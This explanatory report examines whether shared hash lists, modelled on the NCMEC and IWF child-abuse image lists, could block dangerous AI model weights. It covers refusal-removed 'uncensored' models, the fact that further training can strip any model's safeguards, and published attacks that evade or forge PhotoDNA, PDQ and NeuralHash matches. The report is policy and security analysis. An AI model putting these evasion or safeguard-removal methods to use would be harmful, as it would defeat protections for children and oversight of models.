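# Shared hash lists as a model for blocking dangerous AI model weights

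## What are model weight files, and what would a blocklist do?

A hash list is a shared collection of short codes, called hashes, each computed from a file that someone has already found to be harmful. When a user uploads a file, an online platform computes the file's hash and looks it up in the list. Platforms use such lists to block uploads of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), runs a similar one for terrorist content. A blocklist for AI models would contain the hashes of model files considered too dangerous to share, and the sites that host models would refuse or remove any file that matched.

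A current AI model consists of a fairly short program that lays out a sequence of calculations and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that those calculations use. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine how a model generates outputs. Developers set the weights through training, in which they repeatedly run the program on huge quantities of text or images, compare its output with the output they want, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. The program is often public and differs little between models, so the difference between a capable model and a useless one lies mostly in the weights.

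### Inside a weight file

Safetensors is a common format for weight files. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for tracing which models another model came from, describes the format's layout. Each file starts with a header that gives the name, dimensions, number format and position of each block of weights. The weights come after the header. Developers usually split a large model over several files. A model with 7 billion weights takes up roughly 15 gigabytes, or about two bytes per weight.

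An analyst can decide whether a photograph shows abuse by looking at it, but someone who opens a weight file sees only numbers. To find out what the model can do, they have to run it or learn how its maker trained it.

Many users want a model smaller than 15 gigabytes. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely, in fewer bits. The model also runs faster but loses a little accuracy. A popular format for quantized models is GGUF, which programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama use to run models on personal computers. Bin Adil and Aamir report that a four-bit GGUF version of one 7-billion-weight model is 4.4 gigabytes.

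Someone who has the file can run the model with free software, without an account or further contact with the developer. The main limit is hardware. A good laptop can run a small model, but the largest ones need a server, which anyone can rent by the hour from a cloud company.

When a company keeps its weights private, customers send requests over the internet to a model that the company runs. The company can filter those requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can switch off any filters released with the model, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Users can also alter the model itself, and enough additional training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The developer cannot take the model back either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its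 GPT-4o model, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose published weights users were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

This limits what any blocklist could achieve. It would act only when a file passes through a cooperating company's servers. Copies already on private disks would still work, and their owners could share them by other routes. At most, a list could make a dangerous model harder to find and slower to spread.

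### Open-weight models, hubs and altered versions

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually from a model hub, a website where users upload and download model files. The largest hub, Hugging Face, had about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. A repository is a page holding one project's files. There are fewer distinct models than repositories, because many repositories hold a modified or repackaged version of someone else's model.

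Fine-tuning, one of a few standard ways to modify a model, means training it further on a smaller set of new examples. This changes some or all of the weights and costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts, and someone else might use the same procedure to make a model better at writing malicious software.

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter achieves much the same as fine-tuning but keeps the change in a small separate file. Models store their weights in large tables, and a table of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of saving a new version of the whole table, the adapter's maker saves two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and the other of 16 by 4,096. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the full table. The software multiplies them to get a full-sized table of changes,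 which it adds to the original. An adapter does nothing without its base model, which may be an ordinary one that every hub offers.

Distillation produces a more distantly related model, because the developer trains it on the original model's outputs without copying any weights. The new model may still pick up many of the original's abilities.

A model's lineage is the record of which earlier models it was made from. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the base model in a field or leave it blank, and nobody checks the entry. Bin Adil and Aamir cite earlier research which found that more than 60% of models on the site document no parent.

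Refusal-removed models would be obvious candidates for a blocklist. Developers generally train chat models to decline harmful requests, such as help with breaking into a computer network. A refusal-removed model is a version that someone has altered so that it no longer declines. Uploaders often label these models "abliterated" or "uncensored". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July 2026, and that many remained in November. This count leaves out altered models that were not labeled as such. It is also a poor measure of danger, because removing a weak model's refusals does not make it more capable.

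### Two kinds of hash

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from the exact bytes of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 letters and digits, whether the file is a one-line note or a 15-gigabyte model. The same bytes always give the same code, but changing a single bit anywhere in the file gives an unrelated code, in which about half of the 256 bits differ. There are around 10^77 possible codes, so two different files will not share one by accident. The false positive rate of exact matching, the share of harmless files wrongly flagged, is therefore practically zero, provided that the list contains no mistakes.

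Hashes are convenient to share because nobody can turn a hash back into the file it came from. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, explains in *All-time hash data* that companies can block known images by comparing hashes, without viewing, storing or passing on the pictures. Similarly, a blocklist for weights could circulate among hundreds of companies without giving any of them a dangerous model.

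A perceptual hash is a short code computed from how an image or video looks. Similar pictures get similar codes, and the software counts two pictures as the same when the distance between their codes falls below a set threshold. Shrinking a photograph or saving it in another format completely changes its cryptographic hash but barely changes its perceptual one. Because the threshold is imperfect, the software sometimes matches harmless pictures and can miss altered copies. Both kinds of hash find only material that somebody has already identified. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, a guide to safety measures for platforms, notes that finding new images requires a classifier, which estimates from the content whether a picture shows abuse.

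Researchers have tried to build something like a perceptual hash for models. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that computes a weight fingerprint, a compact summary of a model's weights designed to stay similar when someone alters the model.

### The mechanism, step by step

First, someone, perhaps a government testing institute or a hub's own moderators, would examine a model and judge it too dangerous to distribute. They would then compute a hash for each of the model's weight files and add the hashes to the list, ideally with the reason and the date. The organisation running the list would then send it to the members.

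The most important members would be model hubs, cloud companies that rent out storage and computers, and general file-hosting services. Each would hash every upload and check it against the list. Whenever the list grew, each would also have to check the files it already held, since a model may be on a site for months before anyone judges it dangerous. These checks would be more intrusive at cloud companies than at hubs, because they would often cover customers' private files rather than published ones.

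Each member would choose how to respond to a match. It could refuse the upload or delete existing copies, with or without a human review first, and it could also suspend the uploader. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a guide by an American child-protection charity and a group of technology companies, recommends that search engines drop links to models built to produce child abuse images. For some less extreme cases, it suggests that the host let people use a model on its own servers, behind filters, but not download it.

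The existing lists for images and videos rely on four conditions, and a list of weights would need all of them.

- **A stable identifier.** An abusive photograph stays recognisably the same photograph for as long as it circulates, so one code can go on catching it. Users of open-weight models fine-tune and quantize them as a matter of routine, and every such change produces a file with a new cryptographic hash.
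- **An agreed definition.** Child abuse images are illegal in most of the world, and members seldom need to debate whether one belongs on the list. Most hazardous models are lawful, and people disagree about which are hazardous.
- **Someone entitled to judge.** Bodies such as the IWF have analysts whose role governments and companies accept. No institution has comparable standing to rule on model weights.
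- **Members willing to act.** A list has no effect unless the companies that hold the files use it.

The industry's public position on the last of these is mixed. In July 2026, 32 companies and organisations signed a joint statement supporting open-weight models, which Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarised. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still opposed prohibiting open weights, arguing among other things that people defending networks need models as capable as those the attackers use. The signatories included Hugging Face, GitHub and Microsoft, which would be natural members of a blocklist. A company can oppose a general ban and still block particular files, but these three would probably want a narrow list.

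### Whether such a list exists

As of December 2026, no organisation appears to run a general shared list of hazardous model weights. According to IWF's *Generative AI Model Providers*, the hash list that the IWF offers AI companies covers known images and videos, and companies can use it to stop people from uploading abuse material to their AI tools.

A narrow shared list of models exists, or did until recently. Thorn's 2024 guide sorts image and video models into those that cannot generate child abuse images (Category 1) and those that can (Category 2). It divides Category 2 into models that generate such images when a user explicitly asks (2a), models that may do so unprompted (2b) and models that someone has optimised for the purpose (2c). Thorn offers companies a set of hashes of Category 2 models and warns that it covers only some of those in circulation. The guide advises hosts to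 remove any file whose cryptographic hash matches a known 2c model, and urges the industry to build a shared resource of such models.

Even here, the list's scope is a little unclear. The guide describes it as covering Category 2, which would include general-purpose image models that can produce abuse images on request. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, says the list consists of models verified as optimised to produce such images, a far smaller group.

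Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025), which covers the year to April 2025, contains the best evidence of how the list works in practice. Invoke reported that it blocked uploads of any model on Thorn's list and searched again for matches when Thorn added new ones. It had never found a match on its hosted service. We can't tell from this whether people with such models take them elsewhere, which is plausible because Invoke sells a tool for making images and does not distribute models, or whether the files they upload differ from the listed ones.

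Civitai, a hub for image models, reported much more activity with its own internal list. When its moderators confirm a user's report about a model, the company removes the model, adds its hash to the list and searches everything it hosts for matches daily. Between joining Thorn's programme and April 2025, Civitai counted 258 removals of models optimised to produce child abuse images and 380 blocked attempts to upload one. These numbers are rough. Thorn (2025), summarising earlier reports, put Civitai's blocked uploads at more than 400 as of October 2024, and a running total should not fall. Thorn also says it did not independently verify the companies' figures.

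Hugging Face contributed to the 2024 guide, but it is not among the eleven companies that Thorn named in March 2025 as having adopted the programme's principles. It is not publicly clear whether Thorn still maintains its list of models as of December 2026, or how many companies besides Invoke use it.

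## How does the shared list of known child abuse images work?

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and from online companies. NCMEC's staff also compile a hash list from the images they confirm show child abuse. A blocklist for model weights would most likely copy this design.

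### From a first report to a listed hash

Suppose someone uploads a new abuse image to a file-sharing site, and another user complains. The site sends a report to the CyberTipline, usually with the image and details of the account. Members of the public can report by phone or through a web form, but only companies registered with NCMEC can attach images. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent about 21.2 million of the 21.3 million reports received in 2025, and the public sent about 170,000.

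NCMEC tries to work out where the offence happened and makes the report available to police there. Its analysts also label the image with the type of content, the child's estimated age range and other details that help police decide which reports to read first. They labelled 14.6 million files in 2025.

Three people must agree before an image's hash is added to the shared list, according to NCMEC's *CY 2023 Report to the Committees on Appropriations* (2024). A trained analyst looks at the file and proposes it as apparent CSAM. A senior analyst or manager then reviews it and must concur. A member of upper management does a third review and adds the hash.

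Each entry can hold several hashes of the same file. NCMEC's technical documentation shows two cryptographic hashes, MD5 and SHA-1, alongside a perceptual hash called PhotoDNA. A member company logs in and requests every entry that changed between two dates. The reply includes entries that contributors have withdrawn, so the company can delete them from its own copy.

When someone uploads the same image to a second site that uses the list, its code matches the one on the list. The site can block the upload, and since it now knows about the image, it must send its own report to the CyberTipline. NCMEC's software recognises the file there, so analysts don't have to view it again. If the image has already turned up many times, NCMEC may class the report as "informational", meaning it is less likely to be useful to police.

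The list is useful because the same material comes back often. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies reported in 2025 were unique. NCMEC has seen pictures of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Exact matching would miss many of these repeats. In 2023, the reported images and videos included 50.0 million distinct files by exact (MD5) hash, but only 33.6 million by perceptual matching. About a third of the files with distinct MD5 hashes were therefore near-copies of others.

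### The separate lists and who may use them

NCMEC runs several lists, and a company can use any or all of those open to it. The 2023 report gives the fullest breakdown:

| List | What it holds | Who adds entries | Size and users, end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental | Apparent CSAM | NCMEC and other non-profits | 7.7 million hashes from NCMEC and 9.8 million from others; 46 companies and 12 other organisations |
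| Industry | Apparent CSAM that companies found | Online companies | 146,000 MD5 hashes and 3.9 million PhotoDNA codes; 38 companies and 4 other organisations |
| Exploitative | Sexually exploitative images that may fall short of the legal definition | NCMEC | 296,000 hashes; 18 companies and 5 other organisations |

By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. This figure probably covers only the hashes that NCMEC added to the non-governmental list.

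The industry list began under Thorn in 2012 and moved to NCMEC in 2014, according to Thorn's *Eliminating Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Its entries do not go through NCMEC's three reviews, so its quality depends on the companies that contribute. Other members can vote against an entry and give a reason, but only the contributor can withdraw it. Google, one of the larger contributors, reports having given NCMEC about 2.6 million hashes.

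A fourth list covers images that young people made of themselves. It appears to be the list used by Take It Down, a free service for people who fear that explicit pictures taken before they were 18 are circulating. The service computes a hash on the person's device, and NCMEC passes it to participating platforms. No analyst sees the picture, so platforms have to judge any matches themselves. In 2025 people used the service to request help with more than 273,000 images and videos. NCMEC also documents a list for police and two for AI-generated material.

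In Britain, the IWF compiles its own list. Its assessors look at every image and grade it by severity, and a separate team checks their work. In 2025 they assessed 514,831 images and videos, of which 317,101 were new to the list. By the end of the year the list covered 3,224,085, all but 175,000 of them still images. Only 54 of the IWF's more than 200 members subscribed to the hash list in 2025, though members can also take other services, such as a list of web addresses to block. The IWF shares its hashes with the British government's Child Abuse Image Database, which police use, and makes its PhotoDNA codes available through NCMEC.

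The IWF also records what each picture shows in enough detail to sort it under the laws of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It uses the Interpol Baseline too, which sets criteria for material the IWF describes as illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries. A company can therefore use one list worldwide and choose only the categories that fit its legal position. Nobody has drawn up an equivalent baseline for dangerous models.

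### The law behind the list

US federal law makes it a crime to produce, distribute, solicit or possess "child pornography", the legal term for CSAM. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022) defines it, in essence, as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. A reviewer can apply that test to the picture alone. NCMEC regularly receives abuse images that people shared out of outrage or as a tasteless joke. Police may have little reason to pursue those users, but the image is still illegal and its hash belongs on the list.

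Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires companies to report apparent offences to the CyberTipline once they have actual knowledge of them. Shehan (2026), an NCMEC vice president, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Staca Shehan* that this duty does not require companies to look for exploitation, remove what they have reported or include enough information for police to act on. Section 2258C allows NCMEC to give companies hashes from CyberTipline reports so that they can stop the images from spreading, but it doesn't require companies to use them.

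A legal duty can have a large effect even when it covers only reporting. Until the REPORT Act of 2024, companies could choose whether to report child sex trafficking. They sent 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year of the new duty. NCMEC attributes the rise to the law, not to a sudden increase in trafficking.

### Why searching is voluntary

Congress has a constitutional reason not to order companies to search. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government, so police usually need a warrant to go through someone's private files. It does not restrict a company acting on its own initiative. But if the government required or directed the search, a court could treat the company as the government's agent and throw out the evidence, according to *Online Service Providers and Child Exploitation*. In United States v. Guard (2025), a defendant challenged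 the messaging app Kik's review of his account. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that a company is not a government agent if it screens accounts independently and then reports what it finds, according to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken by ECSPs*.

NCMEC's own legal position is different, because the Tenth Circuit held in United States v. Ackerman (2016) that it counts as a governmental body or agent. AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email, and AOL sent the whole email to the CyberTipline. An NCMEC analyst opened it and viewed all four images, which the court held was a broader search than AOL's. Ackerman followed a lower court's decision in Keith, which had pointed to NCMEC's government funding, its legal obligations and the police interests its work serves, as Techdirt explains.

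The government may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but it may not go further without a warrant. Courts disagree about how this rule applies to hash matches. In United States v. Wilson (2021), Google's software flagged images attached to a man's emails, and an officer opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit decided that the officer had gone beyond Google's search because no one at Google had opened those attachments, according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit’s Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* (2021). The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had earlier accepted warrantless viewing after a match, reasoning that a match makes the file's contents all but certain.

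The split widened in March 2026, when the Fourth Circuit ruled in United States v. Lowers that police needed a warrant to open files that Google had matched in a private Google Drive account. Judge Thacker, who wrote the opinion, rejected the lower court's reasons for finding that the defendant had no expectation of privacy in those files. Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week March 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026) described the appeals courts as divided on the question.

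These cases leave companies free to match and block images, and mainly affect what happens after a report. NCMEC and the police can look at a reported image if a company employee has already looked at it, but in some parts of the country they need a warrant if only software has checked it. A law ordering cloud companies to search customers' private storage for listed model weights would raise the same question about government agents, at least if prosecutors wanted to use the results.

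In Britain, the regulator Ofcom has issued codes of practice under the Online Safety Act that require services to use hash matching against CSAM. In November 2026 the IWF's *Thank you for your help* page reported that Ofcom was extending protections to more sites.

### What the 2025 figures measure

The 21.3 million reports in 2025 contained 61.8 million files: 29.4 million images, 26.3 million videos and 6.1 million others. More than 2,000 companies had registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 sent a report, and five of those sent more than three-quarters of the reports. The 78 companies using NCMEC's hashes are less than 4% of those registered, though some of the others may get hashes elsewhere.

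None of these numbers measures how common the images are. NCMEC warns on its *Data Insights* page that its figures do not show the prevalence of any crime, the number of children abused, or the number of CSAM images online. The fall in reports from 36.2 million in 2023, when they contained 105.7 million files, is poor evidence that less material is circulating. NCMEC warned in 2024 that end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading its users' messages, could reduce the reports it receives by up to 80%. Companies have also begun to combine duplicate reports.

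Rising totals are just as hard to interpret. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that reports had grown steadily over the previous decade, largely in line with the number of social media accounts, and disputed claims of an "explosion". A report also doesn't necessarily mean a new case. According to *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), 102,842 of the 29.4 million reports in 2021 went to Britain's National Crime Agency. The agency referred 20,038 of these to local police forces, where they started or contributed to investigations.

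Nobody publishes the share of known images that the lists stop, which would be the most useful number for anyone thinking of copying the system. Google has estimated that about 90% of the imagery it reports is already known, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy. That figure covers only what Google finds, and hash matching finds known images much more easily than other methods find new ones. Companies do not usually disclose how many images each technique caught. We also can't count the images people send through encrypted services or sites that use no list.

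### How accurate is the list?

In 2023, NCMEC commissioned what it called the first outside audit of any CSAM hash list. Concentrix, a company that moderates content for large firms, won the competitive tender and then did the work for free. Concentrix (2024) reported that its moderators had checked 538,922 images and videos against the federal definition, reviewing each one twice. They found 59 exceptions, about one in 9,000. They judged that 50 of these did not meet the definition. Another five were cartoons or anime, two were damaged, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

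This result is impressive, but the reviews were quick. Nine moderators made nearly 1.1 million reviews in eight weeks. Since they spent 40–65% of their working time reviewing, each review took about four to six seconds on average. Three-fifths of the files were videos, and the moderators can't have watched many of them in full. NCMEC also trained the moderators on its systems, though Concentrix says NCMEC did not intervene once the audit began. It is also unclear how the 538,922 files relate to the 7.7 million hashes that NCMEC had contributed by the end of 2023. Concentrix describes the files as all the unique images and videos on the list, so the difference may consist of near-copies, each with its own MD5 hash.

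The audit did not cover the industry list or entries from other non-profits. It tested only whether the listed files belonged there, not how often perceptual matching flags harmless uploads. In a separate check in 2023, NCMEC found that about 75,000 hashes on the exploitative list met the legal definition of CSAM, and moved them to the main list. Companies that used only the main list had not been checking for those files.

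Reviewing a file takes a few seconds, so three reviews per file are feasible even for a list of millions. Reviewing model weights would take much longer because reviewers would have to run each model.

### New and AI-generated images

Hash lists cover only images that have already been identified, so AI image generators weaken them by letting one person produce any number of new ones. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had labelled 77.1 million files, including more than 158,000 images and videos (about 0.2%) that it labelled as AI-generated CSAM. The true share could be higher, since analysts may mistake a realistic fake for a photograph.

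The number of reports connected with AI is much larger, at 1.5 million in 2025, but most contained little that police could use. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of them after detecting possible abuse images in training data, and these had no actionable information. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the rest. More than 145,000 concerned people using AI tools to alter abuse images without a written prompt, and more than 30,000 concerned people who uploaded images and typed a prompt to try to generate new ones. A hash list can still help in such cases if the uploaded image is already known, though the tool's output would not match the list. Only about 7,000 reports involved users who had generated or possessed finished AI images.

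National laws also differ more on artificial images. British law prohibits drawings, cartoons and computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, but many other countries permit them. The IWF's hash list includes 8,988 such items. The IWF therefore keeps a separate list of web pages that host this material, for companies that want to block it where the law does not require them to, according to IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*.

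## How does software recognise an image that has been altered?

A perceptual hash function reduces a picture to a rough pattern of light and dark areas and records that pattern as a short string of numbers. In a simple example from Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), the software converts a photograph to greyscale, divides it into a 5-by-5 grid and averages the brightness within each square. It then gives each square a 1 or a 0, depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than the average of all 25, which makes a 25-bit hash. Saving the photograph in another format changes many pixels slightly, but it rarely changes whether a square is brighter or darker than the average, so the hash stays the same or nearly the same.

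The hash describes the picture as a whole and does not identify the objects in it. Ofcom notes that two almost identical photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

### PhotoDNA

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009. It is NCMEC's main tool for matching images, and more than 150 organisations use it. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, put together an outline from what its creators have disclosed:

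1. The software converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
2. It divides the small picture into 36 overlapping squares, six across and six down.
3. In each square it adds up how much the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically. This gives four numbers per square, each between 0 and 255, and 144 numbers in all.
4. To compare two pictures, it takes the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, squares the 144 differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

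Two copies would be at a distance of 150 if each number in one differed by 12.5 from the corresponding number in the other. Microsoft has not said what distance counts as a match, but Steinebach suggests a threshold between 150 and 175.

### PDQ

Facebook, now Meta, published the code for its own function, PDQ, in 2019. *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (Facebook, 2019) presented it as a way for smaller companies to keep their services safe.

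PDQ shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 pixels in greyscale, then describes it as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine detail. It keeps only 256 measurements of the broad patterns. Each measurement becomes a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 if it is not, which gives a 256-bit hash. The distance between two hashes is the number of positions where their bits differ.

In an example from *Similarity at scale* (Cole, 2026), compressing a picture to a fifth of its file size changed 2 bits of its hash, shrinking it by 75% changed 10, and cropping it by 10 pixels changed 18. The hash of a completely different picture differed in 120 bits.

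That last number is close to what chance would produce. If every bit were an independent coin toss, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 of 256 positions, and usually in 112 to 144. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) reports that PDQ's designers recommend treating two pictures as the same if 30 or fewer bits differ. Under the coin-toss assumption, an unrelated pair would come that close less than once in 10^37 comparisons.

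Dalins and colleagues, from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 child abuse images from ten police investigations. They altered each image in several ways and checked whether it still matched at the threshold of 30.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Saved in another format | 99.96% still matched |
| Shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side | Almost all matched |
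| Shrunk to 64 pixels | Most matched, but many did not |
| Text added in a corner | The vast majority matched |
| Large opaque logo added in a corner | Just over half failed to match |
| Cropped | Failed once people removed even a few per cent of the picture; near random at about 20% |
| Rotated | Performance fell sharply beyond 5 degrees |

PDQ can also compute extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of an image. With these, the closest hash for a cropped image was on average about 57 bits away, so a platform would have to roughly double its threshold to catch cropped copies. Facebook's companion method for video matched lower-quality and half-size copies well, but did much worse when the testers added a five-second title screen.

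### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also wrongly matches more unrelated pictures. Steinebach measured both effects for PhotoDNA on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, a deliberately difficult set. Each picture was 400 pixels on its longer side.

| Largest distance that counts as a match | Compressed copies matched | Copies matched after losing 9 rows and columns | Copies matched after losing 19 rows and columns | Pictures wrongly matched to another |
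|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 | 99% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 86% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 250 | 100% | 99% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.6% |

Compression is easy to handle at any sensible threshold. Cropping is much harder. Trimming less than 5% off two sides of a picture stops PhotoDNA from recognising it at the thresholds Steinebach recommends. A platform could raise the threshold to 500, but then 19% of the pictures would match at least one other picture.

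How strict the matching should be depends on what happens after a match. A company whose staff review every match can accept more false ones than a company that closes accounts automatically. The size of the list matters too, because each hash on it adds another chance that an upload will match falsely.

### Why the method suits pictures

Software can recognise an altered image by using a perceptual hash, which is based on roughly what a viewer would notice, such as the broad pattern of light and dark. Changing that pattern a lot usually spoils the picture. Someone who passes on an image needs the recipient to see the same thing, which limits how far they can change it.

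The limit can be stated mathematically for at least one function. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, studied a variant of pHash, an older open-source function that inspired PDQ. This variant keeps its 64 measurements as exact numbers instead of turning them into bits. They proved that its main calculation changes the hash by no more than the amount by which someone alters the shrunken 32-by-32 picture. Pushing the hash past 1.6, the highest threshold they tried for this variant, therefore requires altering the small picture by at least 1.6. Spread evenly, that changes each pixel by about 5% of the range from black to white.

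An attacker has to change the picture to avoid a match, but a 5% change is faint. People and hash functions measure similarity differently, so an attacker can look for changes that greatly alter the hash but are barely visible.

The argument from human perception does not carry over to model weights, whose user only needs the model to behave as expected.

### Errors when nobody is trying to cheat

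Photographs tend to share features, such as a bright sky at the top or a head and shoulders against a plain background. Dalins and colleagues found that this biased some PDQ bits, especially in the abuse images. Jain and colleagues compared 500,000 ordinary photographs with a database of 100,000 others. At a threshold of 70, PDQ wrongly matched about one in 5,000 of the 500,000. If the bits had been independent, the rate would have been about one in tens of millions. Their threshold was more than twice the recommended one, so false matches should be much rarer in normal use.

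PhotoDNA is usually said to have a false positive rate of no more than one in 50 billion, a figure the European Commission repeated in 2023. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) traced the figure to a 2019 report by Farid that does not explain how it was calculated. They then tested PhotoDNA on 202,599 unaltered photographs of celebrities' faces. At a threshold of 150, one pair of visibly different photographs matched. At 175, there were 32 such matches. A second set, of pictures without people, produced none.

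Whether this refutes the claim depends on whether the claimed rate is per comparison or per image. A set of 202,599 photographs contains about 20.5 billion pairs, so one false match is a rate of about one in 20 billion comparisons, not far from the advertised figure. But a platform compares each upload with every hash on its list, so at the same rate a list of 12 million hashes would wrongly flag about one face photograph in 1,700. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single pair, and celebrity portraits are probably more alike than the pictures people normally upload. Still, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set a goal in 2008 of one misclassified *image* in 50 billion, and PhotoDNA almost certainly misses it for faces.

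Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also cite Meta's transparency report for 2024, which gave a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals. This rate probably covers only the images Meta flagged, not all uploads, so it is hard to compare with their own estimates.

They also found that PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of at least 4,629 images they considered duplicates or near-duplicates at a threshold of 150, and 17.8% at 175. The 2008 goal was to miss no more than 1%. However, the near-duplicates included separate photographs of someone in almost the same pose. PhotoDNA is arguably right to treat those as different pictures, so its miss rate for altered copies is likely to be lower.

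People who sell abuse videos advertise them with grids of small frames. The IWF reports that the hashes of these grids sometimes falsely match harmless pictures of simple repeating patterns.

### Deliberate evasion

Steinebach distinguishes robustness, the ability to withstand normal image processing, from security, the ability to withstand an opponent who studies the hash function and designs changes to defeat it. The designers of perceptual hashes mostly aimed for robustness.

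Jain and colleagues tested whether an attacker could evade five hash functions, including PDQ but not PhotoDNA. They assumed the attacker could compute the hash of any picture but did not know how the function worked. For each function, they tried to disguise 10,000 photographs from the database with almost invisible adjustments calculated separately for each picture. They succeeded every time, except for one picture with one of the simpler functions. They tested PDQ at thresholds of 70, 85 and 90, and evasion at 30 would need even smaller changes. PDQ was harder than the others to evade with changes the researchers considered imperceptible. At a threshold of 90, such changes worked for only 73% of pictures, compared with 95% or more for two of the other functions.

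Raising the threshold to catch disguised copies overwhelms the platform with false matches. Assuming 4.5 billion images are shared on WhatsApp each day, Jain and colleagues estimated that PDQ would wrongly flag about 1 million a day at a threshold of 70, 130 million at 85 and 1.6 billion at 90. Adding the disguised copies to the list does not help much either, because the same method produces a different disguise each time.

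By contrast, the later paper *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash and found all three notably robust against attackers without inside knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result for PDQ, though the success of such attacks depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker makes and how much visible damage to the image the researchers allow.

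For PhotoDNA, the disagreement has mattered less since March 2026, when Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, mathematically described a function that gave the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. The description let them alter an image so that it escaped detection but looked the same to a person. They could also make a harmless image match a chosen hash, which someone could use to incriminate an innocent person. Their success rates were close or equal to 100%, and each attack took seconds or minutes on a laptop. Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use, according to CyberInsider.

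Deryck and colleagues could also recover the rough shapes of a picture from its PhotoDNA hash. Perceptual hashes are therefore less safe to distribute widely than cryptographic ones.

### Apple's abandoned plan

Most platforms compute hashes on their own servers, which makes it harder for outsiders to experiment. In 2021 Apple proposed computing them on customers' devices. Its software would hash each photograph before uploading it to iCloud, Apple's storage service, and compare the result with hashes of known abuse images. Apple would be able to decrypt and review the matching photographs only after an account had accumulated enough of them, around 30 according to its engineers. Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year.

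Apple's plan used NeuralHash, a new function in which a neural network turns each picture into a 96-bit code. Because the function came installed on every device, outsiders could extract it. Struppek and colleagues showed in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) that small visual changes to a picture could either alter its code or make it match the code of a different picture. Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism of its privacy and security.

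Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found that NeuralHash also produces false matches with unaltered pictures. An ideal 96-bit function would process about 280 trillion pictures before two shared a code by accident. In a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrity faces, the first accidental match came after about 70,000 pictures, and there were 12 in total. Heavily blurring the faces raised the total to 270. Apple reproduced these results and said it was looking for solutions. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed.

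Requiring 30 matches would have prevented most accidental accusations, since an innocent person would need many false matches. It would not have caught people who disguised their images. Jain and colleagues modelled a similar rule, with different hash functions, for users who each shared 1,000 pictures. Users with 100 disguised illegal pictures among them were about as likely to reach the required number of matches as users who had shared nothing illegal.

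### Do people who share abuse images try to evade detection?

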